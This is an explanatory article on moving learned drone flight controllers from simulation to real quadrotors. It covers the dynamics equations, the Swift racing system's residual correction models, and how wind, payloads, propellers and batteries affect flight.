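# Sim-to-real transfer and robustness to unexpected conditions in learned drone flight controllers

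## How a learned flight controller is trained in simulation and moved to a real drone

A quadrotor is a small aircraft with four fixed rotors. It stays in the air only because a controller adjusts the rotors' speeds many times a second. Engineers traditionally wrote this controller by hand as a set of equations. A learned flight controller replaces some or all of the equations with a policy, a neural network that turns the drone's observations into control commands. Researchers usually train the policy by trial and error in a simulator, then copy it onto a real drone. Using the policy on the real drone without further training is called zero-shot transfer.

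Swift, a system that uses such a policy, won races against three human champions (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023, *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*). Another, presented in *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026), beat three world-champion pilots in a knockout tournament in April 2025. Both policies learned to fly in a simulator, which only approximates a real drone.

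### How four rotors move a drone

A quadrotor's rotors are fixed to its frame, so their combined thrust always points out of the top of the drone. To accelerate sideways, the drone has to tilt so that part of the thrust points in the direction of travel. The total thrust must also rise so that the vertical part still carries the drone's weight. At a tilt of 45 degrees, the rotors must supply 1.41 times the drone's weight to hold height, and the drone accelerates sideways at 1 g.

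To tilt, the drone needs a torque, which it gets by running some rotors faster than others. Speeding up the rotors on one side and slowing those on the other rolls the drone, and a difference between front and back pitches it. Turning the nose left or right (yaw) relies on air drag, which twists the frame in the opposite direction to each rotor's spin. Two rotors spin clockwise and two anticlockwise, so the twists cancel in hover. Speeding up the two that spin in the same direction turns the drone the other way.

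Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Evaluation Suite for Robust Adaptive Quadcopter Control*, set out the standard equations of motion. Slightly simplified, they are:

| Equation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| dp/dt = v | Position p changes with velocity v |
| m dv/dt = T b + m g + D + F | Mass m times acceleration equals thrust T along the drone's upward axis b, plus weight (g is gravity), drag D and any disturbance force F |
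| D = −k (v − w) | Drag opposes the motion relative to the air; w is the wind velocity and k the drag coefficient |
| dR/dt = R [Ω]× | Attitude R turns at the body rates Ω, the speeds of roll, pitch and yaw ([Ω]× is Ω written as a matrix) |
| J dΩ/dt = τ − Ω × JΩ + M | Rotor torque τ and disturbance torque M change the body rates, against the drone's inertia J |
| f = c n² | One rotor's thrust f grows with the square of its speed n; c is the thrust coefficient |
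| dn/dt = (n* − n) / t | Rotor speed n approaches the commanded speed n* with a delay set by the motor time constant t |

A disturbance, in this vocabulary, is a force or torque that the controller's model does not account for, such as a gust.

The suite's example drone weighs 0.75 kg. Its thrust coefficient and top rotor speed imply a maximum thrust of about 31 newtons against a weight of 7.4 newtons, a thrust-to-weight ratio of a little over 4, and it hovers at about half its maximum rotor speed. At an airspeed of 10 m/s, the drag term alone is 6.2 newtons, so level flight at that speed needs a tilt of about 40 degrees. The drone's control authority is the thrust and torque its rotors can still supply beyond what the current flight uses. The motor time constant is 0.01 seconds, the time a rotor takes to make roughly 63% of a commanded change in speed.

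### From sensors to motors

A policy on a real drone has no access to the drone's true position, so it works from a state estimate, which is the position, velocity and attitude that the drone computes for itself. A racing drone computes this estimate from a camera and an inertial measurement unit, a chip that measures acceleration and rotation. The inertial unit is fast, but its errors accumulate. The camera is slower but can locate the drone relative to known landmarks such as racing gates. The two are combined by a Kalman filter, an algorithm that weighs a prediction against each new measurement according to how uncertain each one is. The policy reads the estimate and issues a command, the motors move the drone, and the sensors measure the result. In MonoRace, the camera delivers 90 images a second and the policy runs 500 times a second.

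Errors can compound in this loop because a wrong estimate leads to a wrong command, which can carry the drone to a place where the next estimate is worse. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that closed-loop operation amplifies every kind of mismatch between simulator and reality. Bahnam and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their own system: the control network is designed for a perfect estimate, which it never receives. Many laboratory experiments avoid the problem with motion capture, in which cameras around the room track the drone very accurately. These experiments test how a policy handles physics, but not poor onboard sensing.

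Researchers commonly compare learned controllers with three conventional ones, which occupy the same place in the loop. A PID (proportional–integral–derivative) controller computes its correction from the current error, the accumulated error and the rate at which the error is changing. A geometric controller works out which way the thrust must point to produce the desired motion and rotates the drone towards that attitude, treating attitude as one rotation instead of three separate angles. Model predictive control (MPC) uses a mathematical model to predict the drone's upcoming motion, picks the commands that minimize an objective function within the rotors' limits, applies the first command, then repeats the calculation. Zhang and colleagues write that all three perform well under nominal conditions but can degrade when the model is wrong.

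### Two ways to command the rotors

Many policies output total thrust and body rates, and a conventional inner controller then computes the rotor speeds. Human racing pilots command their drones the same way. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025), for instance, the policy issues commands 50 times a second and a PID inner controller tracks the requested body rates 500 times a second.

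This arrangement simplifies the learning problem. If the inner controller responds quickly, the model no longer needs the torque and motor equations in the table above. It can consist of little more than thrust, gravity and a drone that rotates as commanded. *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts from this nominal model.

Other policies command the motors directly. *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza, 2022) compared the two approaches on eight trajectories of rising difficulty. When the test simulator matched the training simulator, policies that set each rotor's thrust did about as well as policies that set total thrust and body rates. The team then trained both types on varied physics and tested them in a simulator with more accurate aerodynamics and a 20-millisecond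 control delay. On each of the four fastest trajectories, at least one of the ten rotor-level policies crashed. The thrust-and-rate policies flew all eight trajectories with an average tracking error (the distance between the drone's actual and intended positions) below 15 cm. The real drone had a 60-millisecond communication delay, and the team could not deploy the rotor-level policies on it.

*Learning to Fly in Seconds* (2023), however, reports transferring a motor-level policy to a real quadrotor, and MonoRace also commands its motors directly. The reason to command motors directly is speed. With an inner controller, the designer has to limit the policy's commands so that the controller has spare thrust and torque to reject disturbances.

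Ferede, De Wagter and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end Reinforcement Learning for Time-Optimal Quadcopter Flight*, measured the effect of the cap by flying both types of policy for six laps of a four-gate track. In simulation, the motor-level policy finished in 15.75 seconds and the thrust-and-rate policy in 17.14. On the real drone, they averaged 17.35 and 17.40 seconds over five flights. The motor-level policy was therefore 1.6 seconds slower in reality than in simulation, while the other was about a quarter of a second slower. The motor-level policy's remaining lead of 0.05 seconds was smaller than the variation between its own flights. It also had extra help from a correction fitted to real flight data and from in-flight compensation for errors in the modelled thrust and torque.

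The choice of interface therefore partly determines how accurate the simulator has to be. *SkyDreamer* (2025) reports that accurate modelling of the dynamics becomes crucial with direct motor commands. An inner controller can compensate for some of the modelling error. *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a simple proportional inner controller with incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion, which uses measured accelerations to correct the rotor commands. The results suggest that the second method compensates for part of the mismatch between the model and the real drone.

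### One training episode

In reinforcement learning, the simulator returns a reward r at every step, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, just below 1, weights each reward slightly less than the one before it.

In a training episode for Swift, the simulator places a virtual drone near a randomly chosen gate. The policy receives an observation of 31 numbers: 15 for position, velocity and attitude, 12 for the corners of the next gate and 4 for its own previous command. It outputs a new command of 4 numbers, the total thrust and three body rates. The simulator passes this command through a model of the inner controller and the motors, advances the equations of motion by one small step and returns a new observation with a reward. The reward favours progress towards the gate, keeping the gate in the camera's view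 and smooth commands. Hitting a gate or the ground subtracts 5 points from the reward and ends the episode, so the drone also loses any reward it could still have earned. Without a crash, the episode runs for 1,500 steps.

The training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), then updates the policy using a second network that estimates how much reward the policy can expect from each state. PPO makes commands that earn more reward than estimated more likely and the rest less likely, and it limits how much the policy can change in one update. Kaufmann and colleagues simulated 100 drones in parallel and ran 100 million steps in 50 minutes on one workstation. After training, only the policy network goes onto the real drone.

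A hundred million steps is equivalent to more than 66,000 full-length episodes, and an untrained policy will probably crash often, but crashes in simulation do no damage. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists other reasons for training in simulation: collecting real data requires hardware and people and is hard to automate, while a simulator can run many robots at once, faster than real time, and repeat an experiment exactly.

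### The sim-to-real gap and the cost of speed

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a drone behaves in the simulator and how it behaves in reality. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish it from the performance gap, which is the absolute difference between a particular policy's expected total reward in simulation and in the real world. Nobody can build a perfect simulator, but a policy that tolerates errors can have a small performance gap even when the sim-to-real gap is large.

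A small error in the simulator can also cause a crash when the drone is flying at its physical limits. Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, planned the fastest possible trajectory around a track and had an MPC controller follow it. Such a trajectory uses all the available actuator power all the time, leaving none for corrections. In a simulator with the planner's basic model, plus a 40-millisecond delay and some variation in thrust and drag, the controller completed only 44% of its runs. In a more accurate simulator and on the real drone, it completed none. The team also trained a policy by rewarding progress through the gates, with no fixed path to follow. This policy was slightly slower on the basic model (5.14 seconds a lap against 4.92) but completed every simulated run and 85% of the real ones.

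Reinforcement learning favours whatever behaviour scores well in training, even if it scores well only because the simulator is wrong. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy...*, describe policies that may jump from maximum thrust to zero between one step and the next. A simulated drone can do this, but a real one can't and may become unstable. An early MonoRace policy switched its motors almost exclusively between minimum and maximum, and the real motors overheated. The simulator's equations don't include motor temperature. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that jerky motion can be optimal under idealized dynamics while it strains real rotors and reduces control authority. All three projects added a penalty on abrupt commands, which works, but only against an exploit that someone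 has already noticed.

The clearest measurement comes from a walking robot. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined neural-network simulators fitted to 10,000 rows of recorded walking that included no falls. Policies trained in the single-network versions fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes inside those simulators, but in all 80 test episodes outside them. The simulators had been accurate on recordings held back for testing, so accuracy on recordings of successful walking or flight is weak evidence that a simulator is safe to train in.

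### Three kinds of mismatch

A drone may clip the bottom of a gate that it cleared easily in simulation for several reasons. The simulator may have overestimated the motors' power, or the state estimate may have placed the drone higher than it was. The battery, which the simulator modelled correctly when full, may also have run low. These failures look alike but need different fixes, so *Physical AI* advises identifying the gap between simulation and reality before changing anything.

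Wrong physics means the simulator's equations of motion, or the numbers in them, describe the drone incorrectly from the start. If the real thrust coefficient is 10% below the simulated one, a command meant for hover produces thrust equal to only 90% of the drone's weight, and the drone accelerates downward at about 1 m/s² until the policy corrects. Many simulators also model the motors as responding faster and more evenly than real ones do.

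Sensing errors can send a drone off course even if the simulator models the physics perfectly. If the state estimate is 30 cm off to one side, the policy steers accurately through a point 30 cm from the centre of the gate. Simulated sensor errors tend to be easier to handle than real ones. Aljalbout and colleagues observe that many simulators add Gaussian noise of fixed size, whereas real sensor errors depend on motion and lighting and persist over time. *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds zero-mean noise of one millimetre to the position to imitate the drift of a real estimator. However, noise drawn afresh at every step averages out over time, unlike drift.

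Conditions can change after training, so a simulator that was accurate then may no longer match the real drone. Batteries run down, parts wear, motors heat up and the wind rises. Ren and colleagues argue that a fixed policy cannot correct the resulting discrepancies. These changes still affect the drone through its physics or its sensors, so this category overlaps with the other two, but it deserves separate treatment because better calibration before take-off won't remove the problem. A new condition may lie inside or outside the training range, the set of conditions the policy was trained on. If it lies outside, it is an out-of-range condition, and success in the simulator is no longer direct evidence of how the drone will fly.

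## Correcting the simulator with real flight data

Engineers can measure part of the sim-to-real gap directly by flying the real drone, giving the simulator the same states and commands, and recording how its predictions differ from the real flight. They then fit a function, called a residual model, to these differences. The corrected simulator adds the residual model's prediction to its own, and the policy trains a little longer in this corrected simulator. Engineers don't need to know whether an error comes from drag, a worn motor or a bent propeller, as long as the model predicts its size.

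Swift, the founding example in drone racing, raced in June 2022, and Kaufmann and colleagues published it in 2023. They relate their method to earlier work on walking robots, which had added a model of the real actuators to the simulator. They extended the idea to the drone's sensing.

### Swift's simulator before the correction

Kaufmann and colleagues had already built a good deal of real data into the simulator. They modelled the aerodynamic forces and torques as polynomials in the drone's velocity and the average squared rotor speed, and fitted the coefficients to motion-capture flights on the race track. Their model of Betaflight, the open-source firmware that runs the inner controller, predicted individual motor commands with less than 1% error.

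Swift's simulator included a battery model because the same motor command produces a lower rotor speed on the drone when the voltage drops. The simulator calculated the power the motors were drawing, then the battery voltage, then the rotor speed.

The 50 seconds of flight used for the residual models were in addition to all this. For comparison, *Learning on the Fly* (Pan, Xing and colleagues, 2025), from the same Zurich laboratory, cites 75 minutes of recorded flight for an earlier aerodynamic model. Swift's team relied on the correction instead of domain randomization of the physics, which means varying the simulated drone's properties during training.

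### Three real runs

The procedure had four steps:

1. The team trained a first policy in the simulator for 100 million steps.
2. They flew this policy on the real drone for three full runs, about 50 seconds in total. Motion capture gave the policy an accurate state, while the drone recorded the data from its own camera and inertial unit.
3. They fitted one residual model to the errors in the onboard state estimate and another to the errors in the simulated acceleration.
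4. They trained the policy for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator. The network that detects gates in the camera image stayed as it was.

At the speed of the original training, the last step takes about ten minutes. The finished policy then flew on onboard sensing alone.

Motion capture let the team record bad state estimates without the drone acting on them. In this second step, the uncorrected policy completed full runs on the real track when it had an accurate state. The simulated physics was evidently good enough for that, which suggests that much of the remaining difficulty lay in the sensing.

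### Modelling the sensing errors

Swift estimates its motion by tracking visual features between camera images and combining this with inertial measurements. At racing speed the images blur, the estimator loses features, and the estimate drifts. Kaufmann and colleagues measured the drift by comparing the estimate with motion-capture data, which gave errors in nine quantities, three each for position, velocity and attitude. They fitted a separate Gaussian process to the errors in each quantity.

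A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole functions. Here, each function gives the sensing error at every true state z of the drone. A formula called the kernel determines how closely the errors at two states, z and z′, are related:

κ(z, z′) = σ² exp(−½ (z − z′)ᵀ L⁻² (z − z′)) + ν²

σ sets the typical size of the error, and ν accounts for noise. L is a diagonal matrix of length scales, which determine how far the state has to change before the error becomes largely unrelated to its previous value. The first term is 61% of its maximum when two states are one length scale apart, 14% at two length scales, and 1% at three. The team chose the parameters that made the recorded errors most probable.

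The fitted model can then generate any number of plausible error curves for use in the simulator. As in real drift, the error in each curve changes gradually, so an estimate that is 30 cm too far left at one moment is still roughly 30 cm too far left a moment later. Because the curves differ, the policy has to learn to tolerate many patterns of drift and cannot memorize just one.

### Modelling the acceleration errors

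The acceleration errors turned out to be largely deterministic, so the same state and thrust produced roughly the same error each time. For these, Kaufmann and colleagues used k-nearest-neighbour regression, which is little more than a lookup table. Each entry holds a state s, a commanded thrust c and the difference a between the real and the simulated acceleration. To correct a new step, the simulator finds the k entries closest to the current state and thrust. With k = 5 and equal weights, the correction is

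a_res(s, c) = (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄ + a₅) / 5

and the simulator adds it to the acceleration from its own equations.

The table held between 800 and 1,000 samples, depending on the track layout. If they were spread evenly over the 50 seconds, there were 16 to 20 per second, or one every 60 to 80 cm at Swift's racing speed. The three runs followed the same course, so the samples cover the states along the racing line fairly densely but very few others.

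### Fifteen wins in 25 races

The races took place between 5 and 13 June 2022 in a hangar at Dübendorf Airport near Zurich, according to the University of Zurich's *Challenge Accepted*. Each race was three laps of a 75 m course with seven gates. The human pilots had a week to practise. All the drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion, and the human-piloted ones carried ballast in place of Swift's computer and camera.

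| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins | Opponent's best race time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 | 17.956 s |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 | 18.746 s |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 | 21.160 s |
| All three | 25 | 15 | 17.956 s |

Swift's best time was 17.465 seconds, about half a second faster than Vanover's. Twenty-five races are too few to estimate a win rate precisely. Swift lost ten of them, four after colliding with its opponent, four after colliding with a gate, and two because it was slower.

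The policy's observations included nothing about other drones, so Swift couldn't avoid an opponent. It also couldn't adjust its risk to the state of the race. Human pilots slow down when they have a clear lead, but Swift always flew for the fastest expected time.

The races show that a policy trained in the corrected simulator can fly at champion level on the real track, but not how much the correction contributed, because Swift did not race without it. Kaufmann and colleagues examined that question in simulation.

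### The comparison with uncorrected controllers

They compared Swift with three baselines. The zero-shot baseline was a policy trained with simple physics and a perfect state estimate. The randomized baseline was similar, but its training varied the physics and the observations. The time-optimal baseline calculated the fastest trajectory in advance and followed it with model predictive control.

All four methods flew in four simulated settings, which combined simple or more accurate aerodynamics with a true or noisy state:

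| | True state | Noisy state |
|---|---|---|
| Simple physics | All four finish; time-optimal is fastest | Only Swift finishes a lap |
| More accurate aerodynamics | Only Swift finishes a lap | Only Swift finishes a lap |

Swift's lap times rose slightly in the harder settings. The baselines did not complete a single lap in any of them.

The noise in the right-hand column came from Swift's own residual model. To produce a noisy state, the team drew an error curve from the Gaussian process they had used for fine-tuning, so Swift had trained on that distribution of errors and the baselines had not. The result shows that a policy can learn to handle a particular kind of drift, but it is much weaker evidence about other kinds, such as the errors that might appear in a brighter hall or with a different camera.

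Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely fair. They repeated the test with simple physics and noisy states after giving every baseline the same noise model. The baselines completed more of the track, but Swift was still the only method to finish it reliably. This answers the objection that only Swift had access to the data. But the test errors still came from the training distribution, so the repeated test does not show how far beyond that distribution the correction works.

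The simulated noise also did not depend on how well each controller kept the gates in view. On a real drone, turning the camera away from a gate removes a landmark and can make the estimate worse. The simulated test left out this effect, which is one of the ways errors compound.

The setting with accurate aerodynamics and a true state avoids both problems. Swift's result there is better evidence that it tolerates a change in physics, although the test aerodynamics and the model in Swift's training simulator draw on the same earlier research. The zero-shot baseline failed in this setting, but it had trained without the aerodynamic model that Swift's simulator contained from the start, so the gap between the two policies overstates what the 50 seconds of residual data contributed.

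### Why the correction is local

A nearest-neighbour model can only return an average of recorded errors. Suppose a simulator underestimates drag by an amount that grows with the square of the speed, so its acceleration is wrong by 1 m/s² at 10 m/s and by 4 m/s² at 20 m/s. If the recorded flights stop at 10 m/s, the five samples nearest to a 20 m/s state will all come from about 10 m/s. The model will then return a correction of about 1 m/s², leaving an error of about 3 m/s². If the true error changes sign outside the recorded range, the correction makes the simulator less accurate there.

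The formula averages five samples whether they are close or far away, and the result does not show which. A designer could check the distance to the nearest samples and treat a large distance as a sign that the correction is unreliable.

A Gaussian process handles missing data better. Far from the recorded states, its predictions become more uncertain and return towards the values assumed before fitting, usually an average error of zero with a spread of about σ. The simulator then produces errors of the size that was typical on the recorded flights. That size is a reasonable guess for a new part of the same track in the same light, but it can be much too small if the lighting has changed. Lighting is also not one of the model's inputs, so the predicted uncertainty along the familiar racing line stays low even when the lighting changes.

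Many newer systems use a neural network to predict the residual. A network can continue a trend beyond its data, which sometimes helps, but its output may also grow without limit in the wrong direction. A designer can bound the output to limit the damage, but the correction may still be wrong. The nearest-neighbour average can never exceed the largest error in its table.

### Wind is missing from the inputs

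Extrapolation is a problem of too little data in some part of the input space. Wind causes a different problem, because it isn't in the input space at all. In the equations of motion given earlier, drag is −k(v − w), where v is the drone's velocity and w is the wind. Two drones of mass m with the same state and thrust, flying in winds w₁ and w₂, therefore have accelerations that differ by

k(w₁ − w₂) / m

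Swift's acceleration model takes only s and c as inputs, so it returns the same correction for both drones and must be wrong for at least one of them. The team recorded its data inside a hangar, where the air was presumably close to still, so the stored errors describe flight in nearly still air and don't change when the drone flies outside.

Recording in windy weather would not solve this by itself. If half the samples come from flights with a headwind and half from flights with an equally strong tailwind, the table holds two opposite errors for the same state and thrust. Their average is close to zero, so the correction is wrong for both winds. More recordings would only make that average more precise.

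A model that returned random draws instead of an average could reproduce both winds, and the policy could learn to tolerate either. This is close to domain randomization, with the range taken from measurements. The policy still would not receive the wind as an input, so it would have to infer the wind from the drone's motion or fly cautiously enough for both.

Like wind, battery voltage changes the effect of a command. A table of states and thrusts would not have distinguished full batteries from empty ones, so Swift's simulator calculates the voltage explicitly instead. Doing the same for wind requires a wind model in training, and the policy also needs some way to detect the wind in flight.

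Another solution is to refit the residual so often that the wind has little time to change. Pan and colleagues' residual network takes the drone's state and command as inputs and, like Swift's, receives no wind measurement. It retrains every three seconds on only the last two to five seconds of flight, so it can treat the current wind as a fixed part of the drone's behaviour. When the team reversed a simulated disturbance every 15 seconds, each reversal made the learned correction wrong, even though the drone's task stayed the same. The policy needed up to two updates, five seconds apart, to recover.

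### What a second round of data changed

If residual data are only valid near the recorded flights, they may not be valid for the fine-tuned policy, which could fly differently from the policy that collected them and reach states they do not cover. To check this, Kaufmann and colleagues flew the fine-tuned policy with onboard sensing, fitted new residuals to those flights and fine-tuned again.

In simulation, the two policies differed by 0.09 ± 0.08 m in distance from the gate centres and by 0.02 ± 0.02 seconds in lap time, compared with a lap-time gap of 0.16 seconds between Swift and the human pilots. The procedure had therefore converged enough after one round for this track. Because both rounds used the same track and conditions, the result does not show that either set of residuals would be accurate in wind or in a new building.

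### The limits that the team and others described

Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in Swift. It was not trained to recover after a crash, whereas human pilots can hit something at full speed and carry on if the drone still works. Its perception system also relies on the surroundings looking as they did in the training data, and it can fail if they don't. Too much light in the room, for example, made Swift fail, according to the University of Zurich.

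The team suggests training both the gate detector and the sensing-error model in more varied conditions. This should help the gate detector directly, because lighting changes are visible in its images. The sensing-error model would produce a wider mix of errors, and the policy would have to tolerate all of them, which would probably make the drone fly more slowly.

Leonard Bauersfeld, one of Swift's designers, said in NHPR's *An AI quadcopter has beaten human champions at drone racing* (2023) that a bump from a rival drone is enough to make Swift crash because it has no way to handle one. According to the report, the system works only on the course it trained for, and the different light outdoors would disrupt it.

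In *Drone-racing champions outpaced by AI* (2023), a commentary that *Nature* published alongside the paper, the Delft autonomous-drone researcher Guido de Croon listed wind, changing light, less clearly defined gates and other racing drones among the things a system must handle to beat people in any environment. Neither of Swift's residual models takes any of these as an input, so a longer recording in the same hangar would not have removed this limit of the method.

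### Later tests outside the recorded data

Swift's paper did not measure how quickly the correction loses accuracy away from its data. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this for speed in *Optimizing Control-Friendly Trajectories with Self-Supervised Residual Learning*. They fitted a small neural network to more than 10,000 states from 16 real trajectories, so that it predicted an acceleration error from velocity and attitude. They trained it by simulating stretches of each flight and comparing the result with the recorded path, which avoids using noisy acceleration measurements. They then used the network to help predict three faster flights by the same drone.

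| Flights | Mean speed | Position error, uncorrected | Position error, corrected | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test data, similar to training | 1.6 m/s | 0.097 m | 0.067 m | 31% |
| Faster flights | 2.7 m/s | 0.114 m | 0.093 m | 18% |

The mean speeds are for the full datasets, the first of which includes the training flights. The correction still helped on the faster flights, but it removed a much smaller share of the error. It also reduced velocity prediction error less on those flights, by 18% compared with 33% on the test data. Three flights are a small sample, and even the faster ones were slow by racing standards. Guo and colleagues also point out that their model, which they fit before flight, cannot adapt to external disturbances.

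They also used the residual to plan trajectories that avoid the states where the basic model is most wrong. On the real drone, an ordinary controller had a mean position error of 0.098 m on such a trajectory and 0.113 m on a conventional one. Adding the learned correction to the controller reduced the error on the conventional trajectory only to 0.104 m, so avoiding the model's errors worked better than compensating for them, at least on this course. However, the method depends on the residual model correctly predicting where the errors are small, and those predictions are least certain outside its training data.

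*Flatness-Preserving Residual Learning for Real-Time Tight Quadrotor Formation Flight* (Hsieh, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a residual model to predict the effect of downwash, the air that an upper drone's rotors push onto a drone flying beneath it. The model's inputs include the vertical and horizontal distances between the two drones. However, the residual in *Calibrate Once, Fly Any Team* (2026), which trains teams of cooperating drones, uses no information about teammates, so it can't detect when another drone is overhead.

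Hsieh and colleagues combined a simple physical model of downwash with a small neural network. In simulation, they trained the combined model on 18 seconds of flight at vertical separations of 0.3 and 0.4 m, then tested it at 0.2 and 0.5 m. It still predicted the lower drone's acceleration accurately at both new separations, but its predictions of rotation were less reliable. At 0.5 m, the physical model alone predicted rotation slightly better.

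The network without the physical model did even worse. At 0.5 m, only 10 cm outside the training data, its error in angular acceleration was about 10% larger than with no downwash correction, although it still predicted linear acceleration well. A learned correction can therefore improve predictions of one part of the motion while worsening those of another, and an accurate position forecast would not reveal the problem. The physical model helped because it already described how downwash changes with distance, so the network had less to extrapolate.

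Flight data also tend to be scarcest where the simulator most needs correcting, near the drone's limits. Ren and colleagues note that their own system, which keeps updating its residual in flight, models these limits poorly because it learns passively during stable flight. Collecting more data there means flying closer to a crash. They suggest deliberate exploration that still keeps the drone stable. They also argue that correcting a simulator offline becomes impractical when the drone keeps changing, because each change requires new data and retraining.

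A policy trained in an inaccurate simulator can still fly without crashing because it keeps responding to the drone's actual motion. *Crazyflow* (2026), which presents a fast and accurate drone simulator, trained a policy to follow a looping path without varying the simulated physics. It then tested the policy on a different drone, with a low battery, with a propeller guard removed, and with an extra 11 g, about a quarter of the drone's weight. The policy remained stable in every case and tracked the path better than a conventional controller, although the added weight increased its error. The tests changed only the drone itself, and the path took 5.5 seconds to fly, so they are stronger evidence that the policy tolerates moderate hardware changes than that it tolerates wind or faulty sensing.

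## How wind, weather and physical changes alter the drone's motion

Wind, a payload, a chipped propeller and a weak battery can all make a drone drift or sink, but they affect different terms in the equations of motion. Some changes push the drone off course but leave it plenty of thrust to recover, while others reduce the thrust, and no control policy can keep a drone in the air without enough of it.

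| Change | Terms it alters | Effect on the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Steady wind | Wind velocity w, disturbance torque M | A constant push and a constant twist |
| Gusts and turbulence | w, M and the thrust coefficient c, from moment to moment | Pushes and twists that start and stop suddenly |
| Payload | Mass m, inertia J, centre of mass | Slower response and an uneven load on the rotors |
| Worn, damaged or mismatched propeller | c of one rotor | A tilt towards the weak rotor |
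| Falling battery voltage | Rotor speed n for a given command, and top rotor speed | Less thrust from every rotor |
| Thin or warm air | c of every rotor, drag coefficient k, motor time constant t | Less thrust and slower rotors |
| Ice | c, by a different amount on each rotor | Falling thrust, with jumps when ice breaks off |

### Steady wind

A drone hovering in a 12 m/s wind experiences the same drag as one flying at 12 m/s through still air. To stay in place, it has to lean into the wind until the horizontal part of its thrust cancels the drag. With the linear drag formula, the thrust and tilt it needs are

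T = √((mg)² + (kw)²) and tan(tilt) = kw / mg

The example drone in Zhang and colleagues' test suite has a mass of 0.75 kg and a drag coefficient of 0.62 kg/s. When it hovers in a 12 m/s wind, the drag on it is 7.4 newtons, nearly equal to its weight. To hold its position, it must tilt about 45 degrees and produce 10.5 newtons of thrust, 1.42 times its weight. Its rotors can produce about 30.6 newtons, so hovering in this wind uses 34% of their maximum thrust, compared with 24% in still air.

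The drone has more than enough thrust to hold its position in this wind, but these conditions may still be outside a policy's training range. A 45-degree tilt, which would accelerate the drone sideways at 1 g in still air, produces no acceleration here. If the policy levels the drone, which would be the right way to stop in still air, the wind carries it away.

Many real drones have much less drag for their weight than the example drone. *Wind Tunnel and Hover Performance Test Results for Multicopter UAS Vehicles* (Russell, Jung and colleagues, 2016) reports tests of five commercial drones in a wind tunnel at NASA's Ames Research Center. The 1.5 kg 3DR SOLO balanced a 6 m/s wind at a tilt of about 6 degrees, compared with the 27 degrees the formula gives for the example drone. At 12 m/s, the SOLO's average drag when level was about a quarter of its weight, which suggests a tilt of roughly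 14 degrees, although the drag changes somewhat as the drone tilts. The 45-degree example is therefore a severe case, typical of a light drone with high drag.

The wind also exerted a pitching torque on the SOLO. At 6 m/s, its rear rotors had to turn at about 5,900 revolutions per minute and its front rotors at 4,900 to stop it pitching. A simulator that applies drag only at the centre of mass leaves out this torque, so training in it never requires a policy to maintain a constant speed difference between the front and rear rotors.

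A simulator that is accurate in a light breeze can also be badly wrong in a strong wind if its drag formula scales incorrectly with airspeed. A linear formula and a squared one fitted to the same measurement at 6 m/s differ by a factor of two at 12 m/s. *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor* (Al Tasim and Sun, 2026) uses drag that grows with the square of the airspeed.

### Gusts and turbulence

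In a gust, w changes faster than the drone can tilt to match it. A sudden extra 5 m/s of wind pushes the example drone with 3.1 newtons, enough to accelerate it at 4.1 m/s². The drone moves about 8 cm if it takes 0.2 seconds to respond and 33 cm if it takes 0.4 seconds, since the distance grows with the square of the delay. Response time can matter more than maximum thrust in a gust, which is one reason the simulator needs to include motor and software delays.

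Moving air also changes the thrust of the rotors. *Direct Rotor Thrust Sensing and Feedback Control for Disturbance Rejection of Multirotors* (2026) describes a test in which a load cell measured the force from a rotor on a see-saw that could not move. The motor received a fixed series of commands, with and without turbulence. The paper reports that turbulence produced most of the measured thrust for about ten seconds of the turbulent recording.

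The formula f = c n² with a constant c makes thrust f depend only on rotor speed n, so it cannot reproduce the effect of wind on thrust. When the air hits the four rotors differently, their thrusts become unequal and the drone starts to rotate. A simulator that models a gust only as a sideways force will therefore make the gust look easier to handle than it is.

### Payloads

Picking up a 0.5 kg package raises the example drone's weight from 7.4 to 12.3 newtons. If the policy keeps commanding the old hover thrust, the drone accelerates downward at 3.9 m/s². If the drone drops the package while still producing enough thrust to hover with it, it accelerates upward at 6.5 m/s². This is why Zhang and colleagues' suite can attach or remove a payload in mid-flight.

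The package's position also affects the drone's motion. Hanging it 10 cm below the drone's centre raises the roll inertia from 0.0047 to about 0.0077 kg·m², so the same rotor torque produces about 40% less angular acceleration. Mounting it 5 cm forward of the centre moves the combined centre of mass forward by 2 cm. The front rotors then have to produce 41% more thrust than the rear ones to keep the drone level.

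A payload does make the drone less sensitive to wind. The 5 m/s gust accelerates the loaded drone at only 2.5 m/s², and in a steady 12 m/s wind it needs a tilt of 31 degrees, compared with 45 degrees for the unloaded drone. However, the loaded drone needs more thrust to hover in that wind, 14.3 newtons, which is nearly half its maximum.

### Propellers and batteries

A worn or chipped propeller produces less thrust than the other three at the same speed. Zhang and colleagues model this by multiplying each rotor's thrust by its own factor close to 1. If one of the example drone's rotors loses 20% of its thrust in hover, the drone tips by about 2.5 degrees in both roll and pitch within a tenth of a second, unless the controller reacts. The weak rotor has to spin 12% faster to make up the lost thrust.

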